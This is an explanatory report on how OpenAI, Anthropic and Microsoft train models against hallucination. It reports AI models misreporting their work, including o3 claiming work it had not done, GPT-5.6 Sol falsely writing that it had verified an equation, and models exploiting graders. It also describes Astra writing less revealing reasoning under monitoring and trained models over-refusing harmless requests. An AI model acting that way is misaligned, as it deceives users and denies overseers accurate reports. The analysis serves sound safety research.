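With e = 0.2, the threshold rises from 50% to 62.5%. With e = 0.5, it reaches 100%, so the model should never answer. Wei and colleagues saw a similar result when they replaced their model-based checker with simple rules. The trained model declined about 96% of the questions and got none of the others right.

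## What has OpenAI disclosed since GPT-4?

After GPT-4, OpenAI released GPT-4o, a faster general-purpose model, and the o-series of reasoning models. GPT-5 succeeded both in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares gpt-5-main with GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking with o3, and describes faults in the older models that OpenAI wanted to correct. OpenAI had withdrawn one version of GPT-4o because it was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. o3 sometimes made up experiences or claimed to have done work it hadn't done.

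The table separates what OpenAI wanted from GPT-5, what it says about the training, and what it measured.

| Goal | Training method described | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Browse the web effectively | None | With browsing, gpt-5-thinking makes over 5 times fewer factual errors than o3 in long answers |
| Make fewer errors from memory | None | Without browsing, also over 5 times fewer |
| Admit when a task is impossible | A reward for admitting it | Deceptive answers about missing images fall from 87% to 9% |
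| Be less sycophantic | A reward based on a sycophancy score | The score falls from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main |

The two factuality goals are the only ones for which OpenAI doesn't describe a method. OpenAI says it had both because ChatGPT browses by default, but many requests from outside developers' software don't use browsing. As with Gemini 2.5, it's unclear what earned the model a reward when it searched. The second goal is also ambiguous, because a model can make fewer errors from memory either by recalling more facts or by declining to answer more questions.

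Results on SimpleQA suggest that one of the smaller models avoided fabricating mostly by declining to answer. OpenAI reports a "hallucination rate" for each model and the share of questions it got right. The two never add up to more than 100%, so the remainder is probably the share of questions the model declined to answer.

| Model, without web access | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
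| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Compared with o4-mini, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 49 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and only two fewer right ones. That is about as good as the best trade-off in the published research on factuality rewards. The full-sized model, gpt-5-thinking, changed much less. Both models may have learned to decline when their confidence is below some threshold, and the smaller model would fall below it more often because it knows less. But 42% of the answers gpt-5-thinking gave were still wrong, so any such threshold is low or the model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right.

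The same model improved a lot on long answers but only a little on SimpleQA, probably because a long answer lets it leave out a doubtful date or name, while a SimpleQA question requires exactly one fact. Citations are closer to SimpleQA in this respect. According to Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, a researcher named Asai found that GPT-5 without internet access fabricated or muddled half as many citations as GPT-4o, but still got 39% of them wrong.

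### The grader that finds factual errors

OpenAI used language models with web access to check the facts in long answers. For prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, a grader extracted the claims from each answer and looked for major and minor errors. The share of claims with an error was 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o, and 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3. The share of answers with at least one major error was 44% and 78% lower, respectively.

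For prompts from public benchmarks, including FActScore's biographies, OpenAI used o3 as the grader, in two steps:

1. o3 lists every factual claim in the answer that is relevant to the prompt.
2. Another instance of o3 receives the claims in batches of ten, along with the prompt and the answer. It browses the web and marks each claim true, false or unsure.

OpenAI published the exact prompts for this procedure, which it did not do for GPT-4's self-checking loop. Using o3 to grade its own answers could have biased the comparison, but if o3 undercounted its own mistakes, GPT-5's lead would have looked smaller than it was.

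To check the first grader, OpenAI had people judge the same claims independently, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many claims people judged false. For example, if they judged 10% false, a grader that approved every claim would have agreed with them 90% of the time. The 75% is also lower than the agreement between human annotators in the FActScore study.

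OpenAI looked at the cases where the grader and people disagreed and found that the grader tended to catch real errors the people had missed. That is plausible, since checking obscure claims is tedious. But people judged only the claims the grader had extracted, so the comparison excludes errors in claims the grader overlooked.

In the card, OpenAI describes this grader only as a measurement. For sycophancy, it reports scoring responses and using the score "as a reward signal in training". OpenAI could presumably have disclosed the same about factuality, so the omission is some reason to think the grader was not a reward. It is not a strong one, because the procedure closely resembles VeriScore, the checker that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used as a reward in the same year. If OpenAI did train GPT-5 against a similar grader, part of the measured gain could come from the model learning what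 such graders accept.

### Rewarding a model for admitting failure

The clearest method in the GPT-5 card deals with tasks the model can't complete. OpenAI says reinforcement learning can teach models to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, because an attempt that looks successful earns a high reward. It therefore built tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded gpt-5-thinking for honestly admitting that it couldn't do them. The tasks covered three situations where earlier models had been especially deceptive:

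- **Coding:** the task has an obstacle that the model can't remove, such as a missing network connection, or is simply too large.
- **Broken tools:** the model needs a tool such as a web browser, but OpenAI has disabled it or made it return error codes.
- **Missing information:** the user refers to something that isn't there, such as an image.

Suppose a user asks the model to look up Adam Kalai's dissertation, and the search tool returns an error. A model that supplies a title and implies it found the title online has fabricated both the fact and the search. OpenAI can grade this answer without knowing whether the model remembers the title, because OpenAI broke the tool and knows the search failed. This avoids the hardest part of Llama 3's knowledge probe, as Google's false-premise questions did.

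| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers in impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive answers with broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive answers about missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions it correctly declined (AbstentionBench) | 44% | 53% |

The first three tests closely resemble the training situations, and the gains there are large. AbstentionBench, which outside researchers built, covers a wider range of unanswerable questions, and the gain there is nine points. Training on deliberately broken tasks seems to have transferred only partly to questions that are unanswerable for other reasons. But the comparison is between two finished models, so even the large gains may have causes other than this training.

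OpenAI also used an automatic monitor to check the models' reasoning for deception in conversations representative of real use. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. This is better evidence about ordinary use than the broken-tool tests, but the monitor makes mistakes. On OpenAI's own test set, 81% of its flags were correct, and it detected 84% of the deceptive conversations.

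OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks it used, how large the reward was, or how it mixed impossible tasks with possible ones. The mixture matters because a model trained mostly on impossible tasks could learn to give up too easily, which none of the four deception tests would detect.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes an early proof of concept for a different approach, which trains a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried it by fine-tuning GPT-5 Thinking.

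An ordinary reward mixes correctness, style and safety, as VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* notes, so a model can sometimes earn more by looking correct than by being candid. Confession training separates honesty from the rest:

1. The model answers the user, and the usual reward scores the answer.
2. The model writes a second output, the confession, about how it behaved in the first.
3. A separate reward scores the confession for honesty alone.

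What the model confesses does not change the reward for its answer. Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in and still keep the reward for its bad behaviour. They expect the honesty reward to be harder to exploit than the reward for the answer.

The dissertation question shows why this detects fabrication but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the ordinary grader can't recognise a false title and gives full marks to any plausible one. The rewards in this example are hypothetical.

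| Answer | Confession | Reward for answer | Reward for confession | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented title | "I made up the title." | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Invented title | "I gave the title I found." | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | "I didn't give a title." | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model earns the most reward by inventing a title and then confessing. If OpenAI took away the reward for the answer whenever the model confessed, the first two rows would have the same total, and the model would gain nothing by confessing. Keeping the reward for the answer separate from the reward for confessing makes confessions honest, but it also leaves the incentive to fabricate in place.

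Joglekar and colleagues tested whether models would confess to hallucinating, ignoring instructions, pursuing hidden agendas and exploiting flawed graders. Training made the models' confessions more honest in all four areas, and the models often confessed to misconduct that their main answers concealed. A developer could use these confessions to withhold a doubtful answer or to find faults in its training tasks. OpenAI says it aims to improve monitoring and training.

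Confessions can only reveal information the model has about its own behaviour. If it learned the wrong title from a web page as fact, it has nothing to confess. A participant in the LessWrong forum discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* also raises a problem with step 3. When a model reports that nothing is wrong, verifying the report is as hard as checking the original answer. In the second row of the table, the judge can withhold the reward only if it can tell that the model didn't find the title. The participant accepts that confessions can help while models are bad at predicting which lies will succeed, but doubts that this will last.

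OpenAI doesn't mention confessions in the general training sections of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) or *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), or in its explanation of how it trained Astra's values. It names few training methods of any kind there, so the omission is only weak evidence that its products don't use confessions.

### GPT-5.6 and flagged conversations

The GPT-5.6 card, from July 2026, has almost the same paragraph on reinforcement learning as the GPT-5 card. It says that through training the models learn to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. That could describe training for factual accuracy or for mathematics.

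Its section on hallucination reports test results but no training method. OpenAI takes ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error by an earlier model, has the new model answer, and measures whether the new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones much less often. OpenAI used flagged ChatGPT answers to train GPT-4, but here it describes them only as a test.

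The second measure can improve without the model becoming much more accurate. If GPT-5.5 invented one dissertation title and GPT-5.6 invents a different one, GPT-5.6 has avoided the flagged error but made another. The first measure would count the new error, which may be why it improved less.

OpenAI also replayed past conversations with GPT-5.5, replacing the last response with one from GPT-5.6 Sol. Concealed uncertainty fell by 10%, and false claims of completed work fell by about 30%. OpenAI tested many categories with a lenient threshold for statistical significance and didn't correct for the number of tests, so the smaller change in particular could be due to chance.

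GPT-5.6 Sol behaved worse as a coding agent inside OpenAI. In one case it edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it knew it hadn't. OpenAI suspects that this behaviour comes partly from the model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings. If so, training a model to keep trying can undermine training it to admit failure. Zvi wrote in *GPT-5.6* that the system card contained less analysis of the model's alignment than he would expect from Anthropic, but enough for him to conclude that Sol had "a lying problem".

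### The Model Spec and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's fullest statement of how its models should handle uncertainty is the Model Spec, a public document on the behaviour it wants from them. The first version, from May 2024, tells the model to express uncertainty when a question goes beyond its knowledge. It ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

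This is a more detailed goal than right-or-wrong grading, because it puts abstention above any wrong answer and gives hedging a place of its own. But a ranking has to become numbers before it can serve as a reward, and different numbers teach different behaviour. Suppose the five outcomes score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. For a model with probability p of being right, the expected scores are

confident answer: 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

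hedged answer: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

no answer: 0

All three are equal at p = 0.5. Above that, a confident answer scores best, and below it, no answer does, so the model should never hedge. If a confident wrong answer costs 4 points instead of 2, a confident answer has an expected score of 6p − 4, and hedging becomes worthwhile between 50% and 75%:

| Chance of being right | Confident answer | Hedged answer | No answer |
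|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −1.6 | −0.2 | **0** |
| 60% | −0.4 | **0.2** | 0 |
| 90% | **1.4** | 0.8 | 0 |

Both sets of scores follow the Model Spec's ranking. A developer who used the first set would get a model that always either sounds certain or declines to answer. OpenAI hasn't published the scores it uses, if it uses any.

The Astra card, from September 2026, describes in general terms how OpenAI uses the Model Spec in training. OpenAI teaches the model to understand the document through many varied examples of its principles applied to real situations. It also teaches the model to reason about particular difficulties, such as using common sense as an agent, responding to signs of mental health problems and recognising malicious instructions hidden in other content. The card doesn't list factual uncertainty among these difficulties, though the examples may cover it. The description could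 fit either supervised fine-tuning on written examples or reinforcement learning with a grader that uses the Model Spec.

OpenAI also says that training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they occur in other tasks. These penalties apply to the behaviour itself, whereas a confession doesn't change the model's original reward. They cover fabrication only when OpenAI counts a made-up result as cheating and its graders notice it.

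Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on flagged conversations, and the gains were clearest when it spent little time reasoning. Longer reasoning therefore can't fully explain the improvement, but better pre-training, better post-training or both could. OpenAI has disclosed little more about its methods for the later models in the family. It says in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* that it trained those two models with methods similar to Astra's, and it names factuality among the advances they share. For GPT-6.1 Sol, Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* reports that factual errors fell from 11.4% to 7.7% at a low reasoning setting, on prompts that OpenAI had chosen for their difficulty.

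### Whether the honesty results reflect training

Astra did well on tests of deception. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra and was ten times as likely to fail to admit that its search tool was unavailable. The search-tool test is much like the broken-tool tasks on which OpenAI trained GPT-5. OpenAI says it built two of its other alignment tests after Astra's training had finished, but doesn't say so for the search-tool test. It is therefore unclear whether Astra learned to be candid about failures in general or practised on this particular one.

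In simulated coding work at OpenAI, a monitor also flagged Astra less often than GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and concealed uncertainty. The monitor reads the model's reasoning, where a model might write that it is unsure before giving a confident answer. But OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than earlier models to put incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. Concealed uncertainty could therefore have been flagged less often partly because Astra no longer writes some of its uncertainty down. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training, and it is still investigating why Astra's control over its reasoning increased as reinforcement learning went on.

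## What has Anthropic disclosed about honesty training?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written at length about what an honest model should do, but much less about how it trains Claude to behave that way. Most of the detail it has published about training methods comes from research on models it never released or on other companies' open models.

### Early research

In 2021 Anthropic set out to build assistants that were helpful, honest and harmless. For its first large RLHF experiments, in 2022, it collected human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness but not honesty, because its researchers thought other methods might teach honesty better. That was reasonable, since labellers can judge rudeness more easily than truth.

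Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, replaced the human labels for harmlessness with a model's own judgments:

1. A model answers a prompt designed to draw out something harmful.
2. It criticises the answer against a written principle and revises it, sometimes several times.
3. Anthropic fine-tunes a model on the revised answers.
4. The fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers to new prompts, and a model picks the better of each pair by another principle.
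5. Those choices train a reward model, which guides reinforcement learning.

The principles mostly concerned harm, and people still made the comparisons for helpfulness. A developer could add a principle about honesty without changing the procedure. But, as when GPT-4 checks its own work, the critic could flag an invented title only if it had learned the real one, or could at least detect that it hadn't.

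Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested whether Anthropic's models could identify which of their own answers were right. They used "honesty" to cover truthfulness, calibration and self-knowledge, and worked mainly with base models of up to 52 billion parameters. For one measure, P(True), they sampled an answer from a model, asked the model whether that answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Answers to which the largest model gave a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers beforehand improved its judgment on short-answer questions, but helped less with code and mathematics.

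The other measure, P(IK), is the probability that "I know" the answer, and the model estimates it from the question alone. It needs training:

1. Give the model each trivia question with ten solved examples, and sample 30 answers.
2. Compare each answer with the reference answer.
3. If 20 answers are right and 10 are wrong, add the question to the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know".
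4. Fine-tune the model, with an extra output that predicts the label at the end of the question.

If a share s of the sampled answers is right and the model predicts p, its average loss on that question is

−s · log p − (1 − s) · log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = s. For 20 right answers out of 30, the best prediction is therefore 67%. Llama 3's knowledge probe also samples repeatedly, but it uses the result to decide whether the model should abstain. P(IK) keeps the proportion, so a developer can choose the cut-off later.

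The table gives results for the largest model. AUROC is the chance that P(IK) is higher for a question the model usually gets right than for one it usually gets wrong. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared error, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25.

| Test | Trained on trivia: AUROC | Brier | Trained on four tasks: AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
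| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, P(IK) separated easy from hard arithmetic problems very well. On story completion it did worse than a constant guess of 50%, because it was low for almost every question. It was mostly too low on new tasks, so an assistant that abstained whenever P(IK) was low would decline too many questions outside trivia. Later work on abstention training had the same problem.

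P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, rose appropriately when relevant text was supplied. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, although the training had never included such articles. In contrast, An and colleagues found that abstention training made models decline questions even when a document contained the answer. Training models to predict their chance of success may therefore generalise better than training them to imitate the words "I don't know".

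It is less clear how much P(IK) reflects a model's knowledge of itself. The team compared two models of similar ability with different pre-training data, and each was only somewhat better at predicting its own performance than the other's. A good part of P(IK) may measure how hard a question is for any model. The result counts slightly against Schulman's view that each model needs its own labels, at least when the models are equally capable.

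Kadavath and colleagues hoped to lay the groundwork for training more honest models, but they did not train models to be more honest. P(IK), the model's estimated probability that it knows the answer, comes from an extra output, so a model can have an accurate P(IK) and still invent an answer. To change what users see, a developer would have to use P(IK) to label the questions the model should decline to answer, or to build a reward for training.

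### Honesty as a target for Claude

Anthropic came closest to describing such a step in its March 2024 model card for Claude 3. It wrote that it had trained the models to make fewer claims that they could identify as false. This requires a model to evaluate its own claims, as in P(True), but Anthropic didn't explain how a model identified false claims or what happened in training when it did.

The card also reports a test that counts right answers, wrong answers and admissions of uncertainty separately. On a set of obscure questions, Claude 3 Opus got nearly twice as many right as Claude 2.1 and fewer wrong. Anthropic chose questions that tended to draw dubious answers from the Claude 2 models, so the comparison favours the newer model, as OpenAI's did for GPT-4. The 2023 Claude 2 card names human feedback and constitutional AI as general training methods.

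In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the character and behaviour the company wants from it. The constitution treats honesty as close to an absolute limit. Claude should basically never lie to or deceive the people it deals with, including through white lies or false impressions created with true statements. It should express no more or less confidence than it has, and share relevant information by default. These rules apply to sincere assertions, so a requested persuasive essay or role-play doesn't count as lying.

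Anthropic says it uses the constitution to produce and grade training data, including rankings of possible answers, so the honesty provisions probably affect rewards. The next table lists possible signals that Anthropic has not described.

| Provision | Possible training signal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Assert only what you believe | Penalise answers that contradict what the model says in neutral conditions | A false answer that the model gives consistently |
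| Express the confidence you have | Compare stated confidence with whether the answer is right | Vague wording that a grader can't turn into a number |
| Create no false impressions | Have a judge model assess what a reader would conclude | A misleading omission that the judge doesn't notice |
| Share relevant information | Have a judge model reward useful additions | Additions that are false |

The confidence provision is the easiest to express as a formula. Suppose a model states confidence c in an answer that has probability p of being right, and the reward is minus the squared error. The expected reward is

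−p · (1 − c)² − (1 − p) · c²

which is highest when c = p. A model that is right 70% of the time expects −0.21 if it says 70% and −0.30 if it claims certainty. But a model that always gives a wrong answer and says it has 0% confidence gets a perfect 0, so a developer would need to reward correct answers too. Anthropic's constitution gives no weights for balancing such aims.

### What the system cards add

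In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Anthropic says it continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. This rules out rewards like FaithRL's, which score each sentence of the reasoning. It also makes the reasoning better evidence of uncertainty, because a model is less likely to learn to leave out its doubts if training never penalised it for writing them there.

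The cards mostly present honesty as something Anthropic tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, calls honesty and reducing hallucination core training objectives, but the part of the card it summarises is an evaluation. Anthropic tests for factual hallucinations and input hallucinations separately, and tests whether the model resists false premises and pressure to back down. Anthropic groups truthfulness, calibration and non-deception under adherence to the constitution.

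Comparing finished models, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, did markedly better on hallucination than Sonnet 4.6 and followed the company's constitution more closely.

Anthropic may also have made a model more honest by removing training data. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi writes that the training disclosures in the model's system card were standard and unchanged, but that honesty had improved across the board, especially when the model worked as an agent. He also found the model somewhat worse at handling prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in other content), computer use and adversarial situations. He infers that Anthropic probably removed training on these to avoid dishonesty. If he is right, a full account of the honesty training would have to cover what Anthropic removed as well as what it added.

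### What happens inside the model

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal activity, provides evidence about what training produced. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person. They found a group of features representing "can't answer" that is active by default when a user asks the assistant something. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, allowing the model to answer.

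When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answers basketball, but it declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise. When the researchers suppressed the "can't answer" features, Haiku answered that Batkin plays chess. The circuit can also fail without intervention. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. It recognised his name, which apparently switched off its default of declining to answer, even though it couldn't recall one of his papers. The question about Adam Kalai's dissertation could lead to the same mistake, because a model may recognise his name but not recall the title.

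Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked a model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many separate features, and scored each feature by

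share of unknown entities that activate it − share of known entities that activate it

The best features worked across all four types of entity. One was active for the invented song "Turquoise Submarine" but not for "Yellow Submarine". To test whether the feature affects behaviour, the researchers strengthened it while asking the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown entities. The model declined to answer almost every time. When they removed the feature's direction from the model's weights, it declined much less often.

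Ferrando and colleagues found these features with tools trained on the base model, before any post-training, yet the same features controlled whether the chat model declined to answer. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. On this account, pre-training teaches a model to recognise familiar names, and post-training mainly needs to connect a lack of recognition to "I don't know".

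That would explain why models can learn to abstain at all, but it reveals little about how a particular developer taught them to. Ferrando and colleagues saw similar though weaker effects in Llama 3.1 8B. Google reports adding abstention examples to Gemma's training data, and Meta describes a knowledge probe, so two apparently different methods led to much the same features. Anthropic could have produced Haiku's circuit with imitation, preference pairs or a reward for abstaining. It is also impossible to tell from a circuit how many examples trained it or who labelled them.

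### Methods found by automated researchers

Anthropic researchers have published more detailed training methods for other companies' models than for Anthropic's own. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to correct ten faults in small open models. Two of the faults concern fabrication. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and used the score to plan its next attempt. The agent couldn't train the small models on its own answers or those of any stronger model.

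| | Hallucination | Concealing uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Claims that a supplied source doesn't support | Confident answers that don't signal ignorance |
| Model | Llama 3.2 3B | Olmo 3 7B |
| Methods proposed | 200 | 188 |
| Median number of training examples | 2,800 | 2,010 |
| Possible improvement achieved by the best method | 40% | 39% |

The last row combines several benchmarks. For each one, the researchers calculated

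(trained score − original score) / (1 − original score)

and then took the geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers stay within a source, the original Llama model scored 57.7%. Achieving 40% of the possible improvement there would raise its score to about 75%.

The agents began with supervised fine-tuning for concealed uncertainty and switched to preference optimisation partway through, once it scored better. They kept trying different approaches to hallucination until the end. Training on more examples made almost no difference. The lowest-scoring tenth of hallucination methods used about 2,730 examples on average and the highest-scoring tenth about 2,845. Across all ten faults, 74% of methods used the target model's own answers, and 56% filtered examples with a rule or by checking whether several samples agreed.

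The best method for reducing hallucination also improved results on SummEdits, a test of summaries that the agents never saw. But its score for following precise instructions fell by roughly 10 points. It still passed the check on general ability because that check was too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points, which weakens the claim that these methods largely preserve capability.

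Chen, Wen and Kirchner give the complete recipe for a third fault, deception, in which a model says something it knows to be false. The target was Gemma 2 2B, and the best method worked like this:

1. Record the model's own answers to ordinary questions.
2. Add pressure to each question, such as an offer of $200 for a pleasing answer, and train the model to give its original answer anyway.
3. Put a false fact in a passage, such as Sydney being Australia's capital, and train the model to correct it.
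4. Put the true fact in an identical passage, and train the model to accept it.
5. Mix in ordinary instructions, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore whatever users add to a question.

With 2,000 to 2,600 examples, the method achieved 82% of the possible improvement. Step 4 prevents the model from contradicting everything it reads. But step 1 treats a single answer as a belief, even if it is a guess. If Gemma invented a title for Kalai's dissertation, this method would train it to defend that title under pressure. The best human proposal for fixing the same fault avoided this problem by asking each question several times and keeping only answers that were consistent and correct.

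The researchers also had their agents try to fix a similar list of ten faults at once in GLM-4-32B, a larger open model. The best acceptable version achieved 42.5% of the possible improvement in concealed uncertainty but only 11.8% in misinformation. Another version reached 73.7% and 17.8%, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. Getting a model to admit doubt seems easier than stopping it from making false statements, and some of the apparent progress comes from the model refusing more requests.

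In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some supervised training on alignment-related data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, a set of roughly 2,400 examples brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. The audit combines the faults into one score, so the gap could be larger or smaller for honesty alone. The early version had also already received some alignment training, so the result doesn't show that the 2,400 examples would be enough on their own.

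## What do other developers' reports disclose?

In December 2024, Microsoft published a recipe for abstention training alongside Phi-4, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. The recipe goes further than Meta's description of Llama 3's knowledge probe. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) write in *Phi-4 Technical Report* that without this training, the model almost never said it didn't know an answer. It would make up a plausible answer to questions such as "Who is the 297th highest ranked tennis player?" They had used pre-training to teach the model as many facts as possible, and then used post-training to teach it which questions were too hard for it.

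### How Microsoft built Phi-4's abstention data

The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a trivia question from a source such as TriviaQA.
2. Ask the base version of Phi-4 the question several times, to estimate how often it gets the answer right.
3. Have GPT-4o write a correct answer, an abstention, an impossible version of the question, and an abstention for the impossible version.
4. Turn these into SFT examples and preference pairs for DPO.

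The table applies Microsoft's rules to three questions from the Llama 3 example, with ten made-up samples for each, and to one impossible question.

| Question | Sampled answers | SFT example | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which element did the Curies name after Poland? | 9 right, 1 wrong | "Polonium" | "Polonium" over abstaining; abstaining over "radium" |
| How many questions does TruthfulQA have? | 5 right, 5 wrong | Unclear | "817" over abstaining; abstaining over a wrong number |
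| What is the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation? | 0 right, 10 wrong | An abstention | Abstaining over an invented title |
| What is the title of Edgar Kalai's dissertation? (impossible) | Not needed | An abstention | None described |

For SFT, Microsoft trained the model on the correct answer to questions it usually got right and on an abstention for questions it usually got wrong. The model therefore practises answering mostly when it knows the answer, in line with Schulman's argument. Meta, by contrast, doesn't make clear whether its probe produced any examples other than abstentions.

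The preference pairs use a looser rule. If the model ever answered a question correctly, Microsoft added a pair in which the correct answer is preferred to abstaining, and if it ever answered wrongly, a pair in which abstaining is preferred to the wrong answer. Questions the model sometimes gets right produce both pairs. This keeps partly known facts in the training data, which Gekhman and colleagues' results support.

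Each DPO pair contains only the first five tokens of the two responses. Abdin and colleagues don't explain this choice, but elsewhere in the report they argue that DPO's signal should come from the first tokens after two texts diverge. The first few words of a response usually determine whether the model answers or abstains. If an invented answer begins "The title of his dissertation", training on the pair makes that opening less likely, but the invented title is not part of the comparison.

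The short cut-off has a side effect on partly known facts. Suppose a right answer and a wrong one both begin "The number of questions in". One pair then prefers that opening to abstaining, and the other prefers abstaining to the same opening. If m is DPO's margin in favour of the opening, the combined loss is

−log σ(m) − log σ(−m)

which is lowest at m = 0. The two pairs cancel, and the model stays about as willing to answer as it was before. With one-word answers such as "polonium" and "radium", the five tokens include the answer itself, so both pairs can teach something. The report doesn't say how many pairs each question produced. If Microsoft made one pair per sampled answer, a model that was right eight times out of ten would learn to lean towards answering.

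### Impossible questions and the prompts behind them

Microsoft also published the main prompts it gave GPT-4o. Neither OpenAI nor Meta did this for its own hallucination data. With one prompt, GPT-4o turns a real trivia question into an impossible one by changing a name, date or place. "When did Amelia Earhart cross the Atlantic Ocean?" might become a question about an invented person, Edgar Greenwood. The new question has to sound like serious trivia, so any countries in it must be real. GPT-4o rates each result from 1 to 5.

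The rating covers whether the question is plausible and different from the original, but not whether anyone could answer it. Another of Microsoft's example questions is how many times Earhart crossed the English Channel, which must have a true answer even if it is hard to find. Random names can also belong to real people. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel checked their invented terms against three search engines, but the Phi-4 report describes no such check. A few answerable questions would do little harm as long as Phi-4 didn't know the answers.

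The prompt for abstentions asks GPT-4o to imagine a model that doesn't know the answer and would like to say so. This model can't look anything up, but it can offer related information. That information makes the abstentions more useful, but if GPT-4o writes that it doesn't know the title of Kalai's dissertation and adds where he studied, Phi-4 may be learning to add facts it never knew when it admits ignorance.

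A third prompt checks the sampled answers against an answer key that includes alternative forms of the answer. It tells the judge to ignore its own opinion of the key and to reply true, false or uncertain. The key serves the same purpose as the snippet in Llama 3's probe, and a mistake in either affects the labels in the same way.

Someone who wanted to repeat the work would still have to choose the number of samples and decide what "usually" means.

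### How much of the training data it was

Phi-4 went through one round of SFT and two of DPO. The first DPO round used pivotal token search, which finds single tokens that sharply change the chance of a correct answer and builds preference pairs from them. In the second, GPT-4o judged whole responses. Microsoft reports how much data each DPO round used.

| DPO round | "Unknown + safety" pairs | All pairs | Share |
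|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal tokens | 3,000 | 250,297 | 1.2% |
| Whole responses | 43,842 | 841,842 | 5.2% |

"Unknown" presumably refers to the abstention data. Microsoft counts this data together with safety data, so the abstention share could be anywhere below these figures. The SFT round used about 8 billion tokens, with no separate count for abstention data.

Most of the other pairs in the second round may have weakened the effect of the abstention data. Microsoft collected responses from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4, and had GPT-4o score them for accuracy, style and detail. In 532,000 pairs, the response with the higher accuracy score counted as better. When that response came from a GPT-4 model, it could contain facts that Phi-4 had never learned. The scoring prompt included no reference answer, so GPT-4o had to detect factual errors from memory. The prompt also included nothing about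 abstaining, so it is unclear how GPT-4o would score an honest "I don't know".

### Why Phi-4's SimpleQA score fell

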